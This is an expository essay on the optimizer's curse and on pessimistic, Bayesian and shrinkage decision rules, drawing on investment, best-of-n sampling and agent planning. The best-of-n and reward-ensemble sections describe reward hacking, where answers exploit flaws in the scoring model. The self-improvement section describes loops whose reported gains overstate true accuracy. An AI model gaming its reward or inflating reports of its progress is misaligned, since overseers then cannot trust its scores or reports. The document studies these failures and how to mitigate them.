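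A finer comparison doesn't settle which rule is best either. Xiao and colleagues prove that for any rule that is optimal in one environment, there is another environment where its regret is arbitrarily larger than that of the best strategy there. Pessimism does well if at least one good option has plenty of data, while optimism does well if there is a good option and every option worse than it has plenty of data, because the agent then knows what to avoid. The greedy rule has a strong guarantee only if both conditions hold.

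The pessimistic rule's condition is easier to meet in a long list. Suppose m of n options, chosen at random, have ample data and the rest have one observation each. Xiao and colleagues show that the pessimistic rule then has a better guarantee than the optimistic one with probability at least 1 − m!(n − m)!/n!. This lower bound is one half for two options and two thirds for three. For thirty options with ample data on fifteen, the probability that the pessimistic rule lacks the better guarantee is less than one in 150 million. The result compares upper limits on regret rather than regret itself, but simulations with a hundred options confirmed that each rule can do better under its own conditions.

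This argument assumes that the amount of data on an option is unrelated to its quality, which is itself a weak prior. If people have mostly studied the worse options, perhaps because the field is old and the new ideas are better, the optimist's condition may hold instead.

Xiao and colleagues also defend pessimism with a weighted standard, which compares regret with how hard it is to predict the best option's value. Pessimism is optimal by this standard because regret counts for less when the best option is poorly understood, which is when pessimism fails. Someone who regrets missing a good option just as much when it is poorly understood as when it is well understood has no reason to accept this standard.

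If the agent does have a trusted prior, choosing the option with the highest posterior mean is best on average, so no pessimistic rule can beat it. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) states this result for Bayesian regret, which is regret averaged over both the prior and the data. (The paper calls this rule greedy, but it uses the corrected estimates, whereas Xiao and colleagues' greedy rule uses the raw ones.) Marek Petrik and co-authors have also argued that lower confidence bounds are unsuitable for reducing Bayesian regret. A lower bound limits how bad an option could be on its own, but regret depends on how far it falls short of the others, so the option with the highest lower bound may not be the best choice on average.

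### How the bound grows with the number of options

The pessimistic guarantee requires all the margins to hold at once, and this becomes harder as options are added. The probability that one normal error exceeds t standard deviations is at most e^(−t²/2). For n errors, the probability that any of them does so is at most n times as large, even if the errors are related. Setting n × e^(−t²/2) equal to a tolerated failure rate δ gives a margin of

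σ√(2 ln(n/δ)).

When n is large, this grows roughly as σ√(2 ln n). The optimizer's curse itself has the same limit. Let M be the largest of n errors. For any positive s, the average of e^(sM) is at most the sum of the n separate averages, which is n × e^(s²σ²/2). Since e^(s × average of M) is no larger than the average of e^(sM), taking logarithms gives

average of M ≤ (ln n)/s + sσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest when s = √(2 ln n)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln n). So if all the options are equally good, the average disappointment can't exceed this amount. Both the curse and the margin grow very slowly with the number of options. Going from a thousand options to a million raises √(2 ln n) only from 3.7 to 5.3.

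The next table gives exact figures for independent errors, in multiples of the standard error. The last column repeats the penalties that saved the most lives in the mixed charity field, where half the programmes were speculative.

| Options | Average disappointment if all are equal | √(2 ln n) | Deduction that holds for all at once (95%) | Best fixed k in the charity field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
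| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 1.95 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.67 | 2.23 | about 1 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 2.61 | 2.93 | about 3 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 3.88 | about 6 |

With thirty programmes, the simultaneous deduction happens to be almost exactly the right penalty. It is too large for short lists and too small for very long ones. It also doesn't depend on how much the programmes truly differ. If speculative programmes varied four times as much as grounded ones, the right k would be 0, but the simultaneous deduction would still be 2.93.

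Under a rule that adjusts k in this way, the deduction depends on the length of the list, unlike in the standard ambiguity models. But this means that irrelevant options also increase the deduction. If the evaluator adds 970 programmes to a list of thirty, the deduction rises from 2.93 to 3.88 standard errors, even if none of the new programmes had any real chance of coming first by luck.

### Corrections that leave the choice alone

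Statisticians can correct the forecast for a winner without assuming a prior or changing which option wins. One approach uses the distribution of the winner's estimate conditional on its having won. This accounts for the selection exactly, but the confidence intervals can be enormous when there are close rivals. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) notes that their expected length is infinite. It also describes hybrid inference, a refinement by Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey that first constructs intervals that hold for all the options at once, then conditions both on the winner having won and on its true value lying within its interval. The hybrid intervals are much shorter, but the method needs errors that are approximately normal with a known or estimable pattern of correlation.

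Zrnic and Fithian's own method, the zoom correction, deals with the problem of hopeless options. It tests every hypothetical list of true values by checking whether the observed estimates are plausibly close to it. The test may wrongly reject a correct list at most 5% of the time. An option far below the best gets a tolerance of at least half its gap from the top, so it uses up almost none of that 5%, and the tolerances for the serious contenders can be narrower. The winner's interval consists of its values in the lists that pass.

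The zoom correction gives a wider interval when other estimates are close to the winner's. For thirty programmes with independent errors and a standard error of 50 lives, an ordinary 95% interval extends 98 lives either side of the estimate, and one that holds for all thirty at once extends 157. If the winner is far ahead of the rest, the zoom correction gives the ordinary interval. If one rival is close and the others are far behind, the interval extends about 112 lives either side. The method also works when errors are related in unknown ways or aren't normal, provided that the evaluator can bound how often large errors occur.

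*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) estimates the over-optimism directly for decisions with adjustable quantities. An optimizer that uses past data fits its decision partly to accidents in those data. For each data point, the paper's formula measures how much the point moved the decision and how much that move improved the decision's score on the same point. Adding up these improvements gives an estimate of how much the score is too good.

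The simplest case is choosing a number x to minimise the average squared distance from T observations. The best x is their mean. If the observations have a true variance of 100 and T is 50, the average squared distance in the data is typically 98. For new observations it is 102, because the mean also has an error. The formula adds 2/T times the measured variance, or about 3.9, which brings 98 up to 101.9.

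The criterion generalises Akaike's, which penalises statistical models for having more parameters. In large samples it agrees with leave-one-out cross-validation, which removes each data point in turn and optimises again without it, but it requires only one optimisation. Unlike the intervals for winners, it can change a choice, such as the one between a simple decision rule and a flexible rule that fits the data better. The corrected scores are still noisy, so picking the best-scoring rule out of hundreds brings back part of the curse.

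Whether these corrections help depends on how the decision maker will use the result. Berman and colleagues distinguish a manager who must pick one of several new treatments from one who already has a well-tested default and will replace it only for a clear improvement. A manager who must pick a new treatment loses nothing by using the uncorrected ranking, and theoretical work they cite supports using it to minimise worst-case regret. A manager with a default needs an accurate estimate of the gain. But removing the bias usually makes an estimate more variable, so this manager may no longer be confident that the new treatment is better and may reject a real improvement. In their simulations, the uncorrected estimate was the most accurate on average when the treatments differed greatly, and resampling methods were sensitive to settings whose best values depended on the unknown differences between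 treatments.

### When fresh data repeat the mistake

All the guarantees so far treat errors as noise. Choosing with one half of the data and evaluating with the other is an obvious safeguard against noise, but it can fail when a statistical model fills in the results of choices that nobody made, as *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows.

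Bastani and colleagues studied refugee resettlement, where algorithms assign refugees to cities to raise employment. Published studies report gains of 22–75%. Bastani and colleagues simulated a similar population in which no assignment could do better than a random one, and the usual model-based evaluation still showed gains of about 60%. Of 55 papers in *Management Science* that reported improvements from data-driven decisions, 53 relied on this kind of evaluation.

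Splitting the data doesn't help because both halves can lead to the same systematic error. The model may have the wrong form, or it may use shrinkage, which pulls uncertain estimates towards a default to avoid overfitting. Suppose that every programme in one country has a true effect of −100, but the evaluator uses the charity weights to shrink all estimates towards 0. On average, grounded programmes there score −80 and speculative ones −20, so moving money to the speculative ones appears to save 60 lives per million dollars. A second team with new data and the same weights will find the same 60, although the true gain is zero.

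Shrinkage with the right prior mean for that country would avoid this. If the prior mean is wrong, the optimizer selects the assignments whose value the prior overstates most, and more data of the same kind may not reveal the error. Bastani and colleagues give examples in which the spurious gain is arbitrarily large, even though the model is accurate and stable on past data and the past assignments were random. The model can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong about the unusual assignments that the optimizer selects.

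A penalty based on standard errors offers little protection, because a stable model has small standard errors. Avoiding predictions of unseen results does protect the evaluator. If past assignments were random, the evaluator can look only at the refugees whom chance sent where the new policy would have sent them, and weight each one to make up for those left out. This estimate is unbiased as long as the evaluator chose the policy using other data, but it is noisy. With twenty equally likely cities, only about one refugee in twenty is included in the estimate. Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to two of the refugee research teams before publishing it, and one team has since used model-free estimates to show that its algorithm does produce gains.

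## Out-of-sample tests in investment and machine learning

A worst-case guarantee doesn't show how a rule performs in ordinary use. In investment and machine learning, researchers can test this by choosing options on one set of data and judging them on data not used in the choice.

### Optimizers and estimated returns

Mean-variance optimization, which Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952, is a standard way to divide money among investments. The investor estimates each investment's average return, its variance and how it moves with the others, and an optimizer finds the best trade-off between return and risk. Many professionals ignored the method, which Michaud (1989), in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, found understandable because the optimizer tends to maximize the effects of errors in these estimates. Without constraints, it can do worse than splitting the money equally. Michaud still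 considered the method better than many ad hoc ones at combining a client's goals and constraints.

A constructed example shows how large the errors can be. Two funds each have a standard deviation of 20% a year, and their correlation is 0.9. The investor ranks portfolios by average return minus 1.5 times the variance. If one fund's estimated return is higher by D, the best share of wealth to put in it is

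1/2 + D/0.024.

With a difference of one percentage point (D = 0.01), the investor would put 92% of their money in one fund. But the standard error of that difference is 2.8 points when it is estimated from ten years of annual returns. An error of that size leads the investor to short one fund by 68% of their wealth and put 168% in the other.

The table compares this with more cautious rules, assuming that true differences between such funds average zero and have a standard deviation of 1 point. Under this assumption, shrinkage multiplies D by 1/9. The ambiguity-averse investor considers every true difference within k standard errors of the estimate and maximises the worst case. The investor therefore splits the money equally unless D exceeds k standard errors, and then acts only on the excess.

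| Rule | Share in the favourite if D is 2.8 points | Average risk-adjusted return, compared with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Plain optimizer | 168% | −1.46 points a year |
| Ambiguity-averse, k = 1 | 50% | −0.18 |
| Ambiguity-averse, k = 2 | 50% | −0.01 |
| Equal weights | 50% | 0 |
| Shrinkage | 63% | +0.02 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from ignoring most of the estimated difference, and it hardly matters which rule does this. No realistic test could detect shrinkage's lead over equal weights. But if true differences have a standard deviation of 5 points, the plain optimizer beats equal weights by 3.5 points a year, and shrinkage beats them by 3.9.

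Mark Kritzman argued in 2006, using two example portfolios, that talk of "error maximization" was hype. Michaud, who heads an investment firm, disputed this in a 2019 comment. In the constructed example, estimation errors cost the plain optimizer 1.67 points a year regardless of the correlation between the funds. As the funds become more alike, the portfolio becomes more extreme, but the choice of fund matters less. How extreme a portfolio looks is therefore a poor measure of how much the errors cost the investor.

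### Ambiguity aversion against Bayesian portfolios

Garlappi, Uppal and Wang (2007), in *Portfolio Selection with Parameter and Model Uncertainty*, tested this kind of ambiguity-averse investor. The investor has a confidence interval around the estimated returns, which can be wider for some assets than for others, and chooses the portfolio with the best worst case. Garlappi and colleagues compared these portfolios with those from classical optimization and from Bayesian models, partly by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation. The ambiguity-averse portfolios were more stable over time and had a higher Sharpe ratio on new data than either alternative.

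This is unusually direct evidence for ambiguity aversion, since it outperformed a Bayesian correction as well as choosing on the uncorrected estimates. But a Bayesian portfolio's performance depends on its prior. If the prior is too wide, the portfolio relies too heavily on the estimates, and any rule that relies on them less may do better.

Ambiguity aversion can also help for a reason unrelated to how much anyone knows about each asset. If the interval covers the return of the whole portfolio, the penalty is k times the portfolio's standard deviation, divided by the square root of the number of years of data. As k grows, the investor moves towards the portfolio with the lowest variance, which doesn't depend on the estimated returns. So a good result for a large k may only show that those estimates were nearly useless.

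Sharpe ratios are noisy too. If the returns of two strategies have a correlation of 0.9, the difference between their annual Sharpe ratios over thirty years of new data has a standard error of about 0.08, so a lead of 0.1 could easily be luck.

### The equal-weights benchmark

DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) ran a broader comparison in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, testing 14 models on seven datasets. The models included plain mean-variance optimization and extensions designed to reduce estimation error. The benchmark was the 1/N rule, which divides the money equally among N assets and needs no estimates.

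DeMiguel and colleagues compared Sharpe ratios, the amount of trading each model required, and certainty-equivalent returns, meaning the safe return that an investor would find as good as the risky one. They found that none of the 14 models was consistently better than 1/N on these measures, and concluded that estimation error more than cancels the gain from optimal diversification.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer popularized a version of this result, writing that an investor with fifty funds would need about 500 years of data before mean-variance optimization beat 1/N. Collins warns in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy* that the research behind this claim is messier. The required time depends heavily on how much the assets differ. In the two-fund example, the plain optimizer needs 80 years of data to beat equal weights if the true returns differ by 1 point, but only a little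 over three years if they differ by 5.

Later work supports the equally weighted portfolio as a benchmark but does not show that it is unbeatable. Gelmini and Uberti (2024) replicated the comparison with the same strategies and found that the equally weighted portfolio is still a challenging benchmark. Mynbayeva, Lamb and Zhao (2021) found evidence that shrinkage improves performance when applied to the covariance matrix, which describes how the assets' returns vary and move together.

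Equal weights do well partly because somebody has already chosen sensible assets. The data DeMiguel and colleagues used included ten sector portfolios of the S&P 500, each a diversified basket of large companies. A list of charities or research plans may contain many that achieve nothing, and giving each an equal share would waste most of the money. Someone who must pick a single plan can't use equal weights.

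### Equal weights from extreme ambiguity

Ambiguity aversion can also lead an investor to equal weights. Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal (2012) prove in *The 1/N investment strategy is optimal under high model ambiguity* that, for a broad class of risk measures, the best portfolio approaches equal weights as uncertainty about the probabilities grows.

A simplified derivation shows why. Suppose the true average returns could lie anywhere within a distance κ of the estimates, where distance is the square root of the sum of the squared errors. The worst case for a portfolio puts the largest errors on the largest holdings, and lowers the portfolio's return by

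κ × √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_N²),

where the w's are the shares of wealth in each asset. Putting everything in one asset makes this loss κ, while dividing the money equally among thirty makes it only 0.18κ. If two assets have estimated returns of 10% and 4%, an investor who ignores other risks puts everything in the first until κ exceeds 6 points. The first asset's share is 69% when κ is 12 points, and 54% when it is 60 points.

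The hedge works because the combined size of the errors is limited. If every return could be κ too high at once, the worst case would lower the portfolio's return by κ however the investor split the money. Buchak's maxmin donor likewise splits a donation only when the unknown probabilities constrain each other.

Pflug and colleagues also used market data to show the portfolios converging to equal weights. This illustrates how the model behaves, but it isn't evidence that investors should be so uncertain. Pflug and Pohl (2017) point out in *A Review on Ambiguity in Stochastic Portfolio Optimization* that investors can often estimate the distribution of each asset's returns accurately. An investor who can do that has no reason to treat everything as equally unknown.

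The Effective Altruism Forum post *even allocation strategy under high model ambiguity* applies the theorem to donations. It argues that doing nothing is one of the N options, so if it is as ambiguous as the others, it should get only 1/N of the budget. The post limits this to cases where ambiguity is high and similar for all options, which excludes the case that matters most for the optimizer's curse, where some estimates are noisier than others.

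### Best-of-n sampling and the rise and fall of quality

In best-of-n sampling, a language model generates n answers to the same question. A second model, usually called a reward model, scores each one, and the user receives the answer with the highest score. Developers train the reward model on limited data, often human judgements about which of two answers is better, so each score is an estimate with some error.

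Noise alone would not make a large number of candidates harmful. Suppose quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The chosen candidate's average quality then rises from 1.25 standard deviations above the mean with 16 candidates to 2.29 with 1,000.

Suppose also that one answer in a thousand has some feature, such as impressive formatting, that gives it an extremely high score although its quality is only average. Whenever such answers appear among the candidates, one of them is chosen. This seldom happens with 16 candidates, but there is a 63% chance of it with a thousand. The average quality of the chosen answer rises from 1.23 with 16 candidates to 1.60 with a hundred, then falls to 0.84 with a thousand and almost zero with eight thousand.

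Researchers call this fall in true quality overoptimization or reward hacking. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated the scores of a fixed "gold-standard" model as true quality, because having people judge every answer would have cost too much. They then trained smaller scoring models on its judgements. As they selected answers more strongly by the smaller models' scores, true quality first rose and then fell.

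The amount of selection can be measured by K, the KL divergence (or relative entropy) between the chosen answers and the model's ordinary ones. For best-of-n sampling, K is conventionally calculated as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 8 when n is 8,192. True quality at first grew roughly in proportion to √K. Reinforcement learning, which trains the language model to get high scores, required a larger K than best-of-n sampling, both to improve answers and to overoptimize. But the relationship between the score and true quality was similar for both methods. Larger language models gained less from selection, but the gap between score and true quality was about the same as for smaller models.

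Using a model as the judge makes such experiments cheap, but the experiments would miss any error that the judge shares with the smaller models. The policy evaluations that Bastani and colleagues criticise miss the same kind of bias.

### Groups of scoring models

A natural remedy is to train several scoring models and be wary when they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, describe three ways to combine their scores:

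- The mean of the scores, which isn't cautious, because one large overestimate can still raise it.
- The lowest score, which protects against overestimates as long as at least one model doesn't overestimate.
- The mean minus λ times the variance of the scores.

The second rule is maxmin, with each scoring model treated as one candidate for the truth. The third has the same form as mean-variance preferences and the same flaw: it can reject an answer even when every model scores it at least as high as the alternative, because one especially high score raises the variance. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) favours the minimum over both the mean and a lower confidence bound. To save computing power, its method adds several small scoring layers to a single language model instead of training several large models.

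The models in a group can all be wrong in the same way. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested groups of models both in reinforcement learning and in reranking finished answers. Groups did better than single models. Groups whose members were pretrained separately, pretraining being the first and longest stage of training, did better than groups whose members differed only in the final stage. But even these groups did not eliminate reward hacking, because all their members made similar kinds of errors.

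If half of each model's error variance is common to the group, averaging five models removes 40% of the variance, and adding more models can never remove more than 50%. Penalizing disagreement doesn't reduce this shared error either. Later researchers tried to make groups more varied or run them with less computation. *UMM-RM* (2025) surveys this work and reports that adapting each model's internal layers separately worked better than putting separate scoring layers on a shared model.

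### Limiting how far the choice can stray

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain why a scoring model with good average accuracy can still make large errors when it chooses among many candidates, n. Let ε² be the model's average squared error on ordinary answers. If all of this error falls on a fraction p of answers, each of their scores is wrong by ε/√p. A search through n candidates will probably find one of these answers once p is about 1/n, so the error on the chosen answer can be as large as ε√n. With ε = 0.1, a hundred candidates are enough to find an answer whose score is wrong by 1. A small n avoids this danger, but the candidates may not include a good answer.

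The alternative method finds a threshold and accepts answers at random, with a probability proportional to how far each score exceeds the threshold, rather than subtracting a penalty from each score. A parameter β controls the threshold. For example, suppose four equally common answers have scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4. With β = 1, the threshold is 5/3, and the method returns the answers scoring 2, 3 and 4 with probabilities of 8%, 33% and 58%. A higher β makes these probabilities more even. Because very high scores never completely determine the choice, adding candidates can't push performance below a fixed bound.

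Huang and colleagues tested the method on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics and college science questions, with several language models and four scoring models. They compared it with best-of-n sampling at n = 8,192. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy on GSM8K over the unaided language model.

| Scoring model (parameters) | Phi-3-Mini, pessimistic | Phi-3-Mini, best-of-n | Mistral-7B, pessimistic | Mistral-7B, best-of-n |
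|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | +0.9 | −5.6 | +4.2 | −12.1 |
| Gemma (2 billion) | +5.6 | +4.1 | +25.4 | +22.5 |
| Llama (3 billion) | +12.0 | +12.1 | +57.3 | +58.3 |
| ArmoRM (7 billion) | +12.4 | +13.1 | +53.2 | +63.7 |

Pessimism did clearly better than best-of-n sampling with the weakest scoring model and clearly worse with the largest one on Mistral-7B. Many of the smaller differences were not statistically significant. The comparison favours pessimism, since it uses the best β but a fixed n. Huang and colleagues found that best-of-n sampling with a well-chosen n does about as well as pessimism. They suspect this is because the tests mark each answer only as right or wrong, and that a finer measure, such as whether a proof is correct throughout, might favour pessimism.

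### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalize each answer separately. They train a small network on ordinary answers to predict the scoring model's internal features. When the network predicts an answer's features badly, the answer is probably unlike those used in training, so the method lowers its score. The training answers don't need to be labeled as correct or incorrect.

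The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the same small OASST scoring model and up to n = 512 candidates. The penalty network was trained only on GSM8K, so the other two tests also measure how well it transfers to unfamiliar questions. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
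| Score only | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Score and penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty only | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

At n = 512, adding the penalty raises accuracy on GSM8K by 9.6 percentage points. The paper's headline gain of 15.5% is relative, and compares the combined method's peak accuracy with the plain method's final accuracy. On the two harder tests, ignoring the scoring model's scores gives the highest accuracy.

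In one case, the scoring model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of a thousand, and the penalty moved it to 996th. A short, correct answer in the requested format rose from 976th to first. Part of the gain may therefore come from preferring answers that follow the usual format. The gain also depends on how unfamiliarity is measured. Penalising errors in predicting the features of a randomly initialised network raised final accuracy to at most 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the scoring model's own features. Larger predictors fitted the features better but worked less well, because they also got better at predicting the features of unusual answers.

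### How much selection the data can support

More data on people's preferences should make it safe to search further. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how much further by treating best-of-n sampling as a choice among normal draws with noisy comparisons between them. M comparisons provide information on at most 2M answers, so the expected gain can't exceed that of picking the best of 2M answers with perfect knowledge, which is at most about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations. Limiting selection to a divergence of K also caps the gain at √(2K) standard deviations. The useful amount of selection therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

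To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of true quality and trained scoring models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions and recorded the highest true quality reached at any n. A curve in √(ln M) explained 97–99% of the variation across data sizes when the comparisons were noise-free, and about 95–96% when noise had reversed a third of them. With noise, a curve in ln M fitted about equally well, so the exact shape is less certain. In either case, the returns to more data diminish quickly, since √(ln M) grows by only 40% when the data grow five-hundredfold.

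In the proof, the scoring rule that comes within a constant factor of the limit uses shrinkage, scoring each answer by its posterior mean. With that rule, the average true quality of the chosen answer equals its average score, so searching harder can't make the choice worse on average. In this model, overoptimization comes from scores that differ from the correct posterior means, not from selection itself.

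### Systems that revise their own instructions

Some AI systems improve themselves by proposing changes and keeping those that score better on a small set of test questions. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) compared ways to decide which changes to keep. In their main study, language models rewrote their own instructions, four proposals at a time, for up to twenty rounds. The questions involved classifying queries or solving school mathematics problems. Hu and Tang fixed their hypotheses before starting the runs and checked the results on 600 questions not used in the selection.

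The greedy rule keeps the best proposal if its measured gain is positive. The Bayesian rule uses shrinkage. If proposals change accuracy by μ on average, their true effects have a standard deviation of s, and the measurement error is independent with a standard deviation of e, then the posterior mean is positive only if the measured gain exceeds

−μe²/s².

Most proposals after the first round made the instructions worse, so μ was negative and the threshold positive. With plausible values of μ = −5 and s = 5 percentage points, the threshold is about 12.5 points for 16 test questions and 0.8 points for 256. A conventional 5% significance test would require gains of about 13 and 3.3 points. That is about right for the small set but about four times too high for the large one, because the significance test's threshold is proportional to the standard error, while the correct threshold is proportional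 to its square.

The systems' scores overstated their progress. With 16 test questions, the greedy rule's final score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on new questions, and with 256 questions the gap was 1 to 5 points. Shrinkage corrected much of this error within a single round. In a separate check with 16 questions, the average measured advantage of the winning proposals was 5 points off the true figure without shrinkage and within 0.6 points with it.

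But better forecasts did not produce better systems. Over complete runs with 16 questions, the Bayesian rule ended 2.1 points below the greedy rule, a difference that could be due to chance. Choosing on half the questions and confirming on the rest ended 1.6 points below the greedy rule. On the question-classification task TREC, significance tests lowered the score by 7.4 points with a small model and 12.3 with a larger one, which was most of the available gain.

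One possible reason is that the systems reused the same questions in every round. An instruction that won partly by luck keeps its inflated score, and the next proposal has to beat that score. This makes the greedy rule more cautious than it appears, so adding a threshold may make it too cautious. The Bayesian rule also needed a prior from earlier pilot runs, and it did worst on the task where that prior came from a single run.

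Published tools for improving instructions had the same problem. With 16 validation questions, the reported gain from one tool, GEPA, was 38.8 points on TREC, but the true gain was 19.2. Using 256 questions nearly eliminated the overestimate but didn't increase the true gain, partly because the smaller set allowed about ten times as much search. Hu and Tang recommend testing the first and the current instructions on fresh questions. In their runs, using 64 fresh questions cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7.

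### When caution paid and who set the penalty

In both fields, choosing the option with the best estimate failed when the estimates were weak and the search was free to pick overestimated options. Ten years of returns are weak evidence about which of two similar funds is better, and the OASST scoring model scored mathematics inaccurately. Pessimism helped most in such cases. With a better scoring model, it improved results little and sometimes made them much worse.

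Restricting the search captured much of the same benefit. On GSM8K, stopping the plain method at its best n would have gained 7.8 of the 9.6 points that Yu and colleagues' penalty added at n = 512. On the two harder tests, the plain method at its best n beat the combined score and penalty at n = 512. Equal weights are a similarly simple alternative in investment, but they need no tuning, whereas the best n is known only in hindsight.

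The evidence on whether pessimism or shrinkage works better is mixed. Garlappi and colleagues found that ambiguity-averse portfolios did better than Bayesian ones. But in Hu and Tang's runs on TREC, the Bayesian rule ended only 1.3 and 2.5 points below the greedy rule, while the significance tests caused a much larger loss. Those tests resemble a lower confidence bound rule because they accept a change only if the estimated improvement exceeds a fixed number of standard errors.

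Much of pessimism's success also depended on setting the penalty well. Huang and colleagues reported results for the best β. Yu and colleagues found that the best mix on GSM8K gave the penalty a weight of 0.6 to 0.8, but on the harder tests a weight of 1 beat the mix they used. Hu and Tang fixed their corrections before the main runs and found no overall gain from them. Tuning a penalty reliably requires answers whose true quality is known, and with enough of those a developer could also estimate how far to shrink the scores.

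## Which model would suit a cautious AI agent choosing among many plans

An AI agent that plans by searching is in the charity evaluator's position, but with a much longer list. It may generate millions of plans, estimate the value of each, and carry out the one that looks best. A good decision rule for such an agent would:

- adjust a plan's estimate more when the evidence for it is weaker;
- keep working when the search covers millions of plans;
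- allow for errors that many plans share;
- let the agent replan without reversing its choices for no good reason;
- never pick a dominated plan;
- leave the agent something sensible to do when no plan is safe;
- run on a real computer.

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes two extremes: a system that avoids all action is safe but useless, and one that simply maximises expected utility has a serious chance of bad outcomes.

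### A very low confidence bound

One proposal for AI agents is to rank plans by a lower confidence bound that gets stricter as the agent compares more plans. An agent comparing 500,000 goals, each with its own unknown mean and spread, has about a million uncertain quantities, so it would rank the goals by a bound it is 99.9999% sure of. It would ignore goals with no chance of ranking first, and use a less strict bound if the goals shared their uncertainties.

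With normal errors, this means deducting 4.75 standard errors. That is a sensible amount, because if 500,000 options are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest estimate is on average 4.72 standard errors too high. In a charity field with 250,000 grounded and 250,000 speculative programmes, a rough calculation puts the best fixed k at about 10, but a k of 4.75 would lead to the same choice more than 99% of the time.

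The example that accompanies the proposal is less convincing. Plan A is worth 1 for certain. Plan B has a 1% chance of being worth −1,000,000,000 and a 99% chance of being worth +10,000,002. The example puts B's mean at 1.98, so that an agent maximising expected value would choose B. But the mean is actually

0.01 × (−1,000,000,000) + 0.99 × 10,000,002 ≈ −100,000,

so that agent already rejects B. Raising the good outcome to about 10.1 million would repair the example. B would then be better than A by about 1, and adding one in a billion to the chance of disaster would reverse the ranking.

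Even in the repaired example, an agent maximising expected value would want to investigate B first. If it learned whether B is disastrous, it could choose A if so and B if not. That information is worth about 10 million on average, so the agent should be willing to give up almost that much to get it. The example also has only two options, so it tests caution about hypotheses and hardly involves choosing the best of many estimates.

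The main weakness of such a strict bound is that any hypothesis with a probability above one in a million can determine a plan's score. An ambitious plan usually ends in disaster under at least one such hypothesis, so the agent may reject every plan because of probabilities it can't estimate well.

### Bayesian expected value and Goodhart's law

A hierarchical Bayesian agent learns its prior partly from the plans themselves and picks the plan with the highest posterior mean. If its model is right, this removes the optimizer's curse however long the search is, without reversals or dominated choices.

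In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski argues that this is not enough. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good guide once someone optimises it, and the optimizer's curse is one example. Demski thinks an agent's estimates should at least be calibrated, meaning that nobody could improve them by systematically raising or lowering them according to their size. A Bayesian with a wrong prior may never become calibrated. Even a calibrated agent has seen few extreme values, so it has little evidence about the plans that a long search tends to find. The *AISC team report* adds that the best-looking actions usually lie far from those the designers have good data on, so the agent has to rely heavily on its prior.

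Averaging can also sacrifice the goal that matters. Suppose an agent assigns equal probability to three accounts of what people value. One plan is worth 100 under two of them and −100 under the third, and another is worth 30 under all three. The agent picks the first because its average is higher, at about 33, although it is terrible if the third account is right. Demski suggests that the true goal may need more than half the weight to be guaranteed any consideration. A commenter on the essay replies that this depends on how large the losses are. If the first plan were worth −1,000 under the third account, its average would be about −267 and the agent would reject it.

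The problem is worse if none of the agent's hypotheses is true. Suppose a kind of plan succeeds half of the time, but the agent considers only success rates of 25% and 75%. Each success triples the odds in favour of 75%, and each failure divides them by three. After 55 successes in 100 trials, the odds are 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1, in favour of 75%. After 45 successes, the agent would be just as sure of 25%.

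Suppose an agent gains 1 when a plan succeeds and loses 1.5 when it fails. If it is sure that its plans succeed 75% of the time, it expects to gain 0.375 per plan on average. If they actually succeed only 50% of the time, it loses 0.25 on average. When such an agent compares many kinds of plan, it tends to pick the ones whose chances it overestimates.

Researchers call an environment non-realizable when it is not among the agent's hypotheses. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* treats this as relevant to many situations important to AI safety. Non-realizability is hard to avoid because the world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complex as the agent.

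### The worst case over the most probable models

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that applies maxmin to its most probable models of the world. The agent adds models in descending order of posterior probability until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95%. It then follows the plan with the best worst case among those models.

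If the true model is in this set, no plan's worst-case expected value can be higher than its true expected value. This holds for every plan at once, so a search through a million plans needs no larger penalty than a choice between two, whether or not the errors in their estimates are correlated.

A pessimistic agent explores little, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, such as a person, who can act on its behalf. The agent asks the mentor to act if it predicts that the mentor would do sufficiently better than the agent's own worst case, or if the worst case for every plan is zero. If the agent's models include the true one, it eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less. It can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between rewards of 1 and 1/2, the agent learns to choose 1 more than half of the time.

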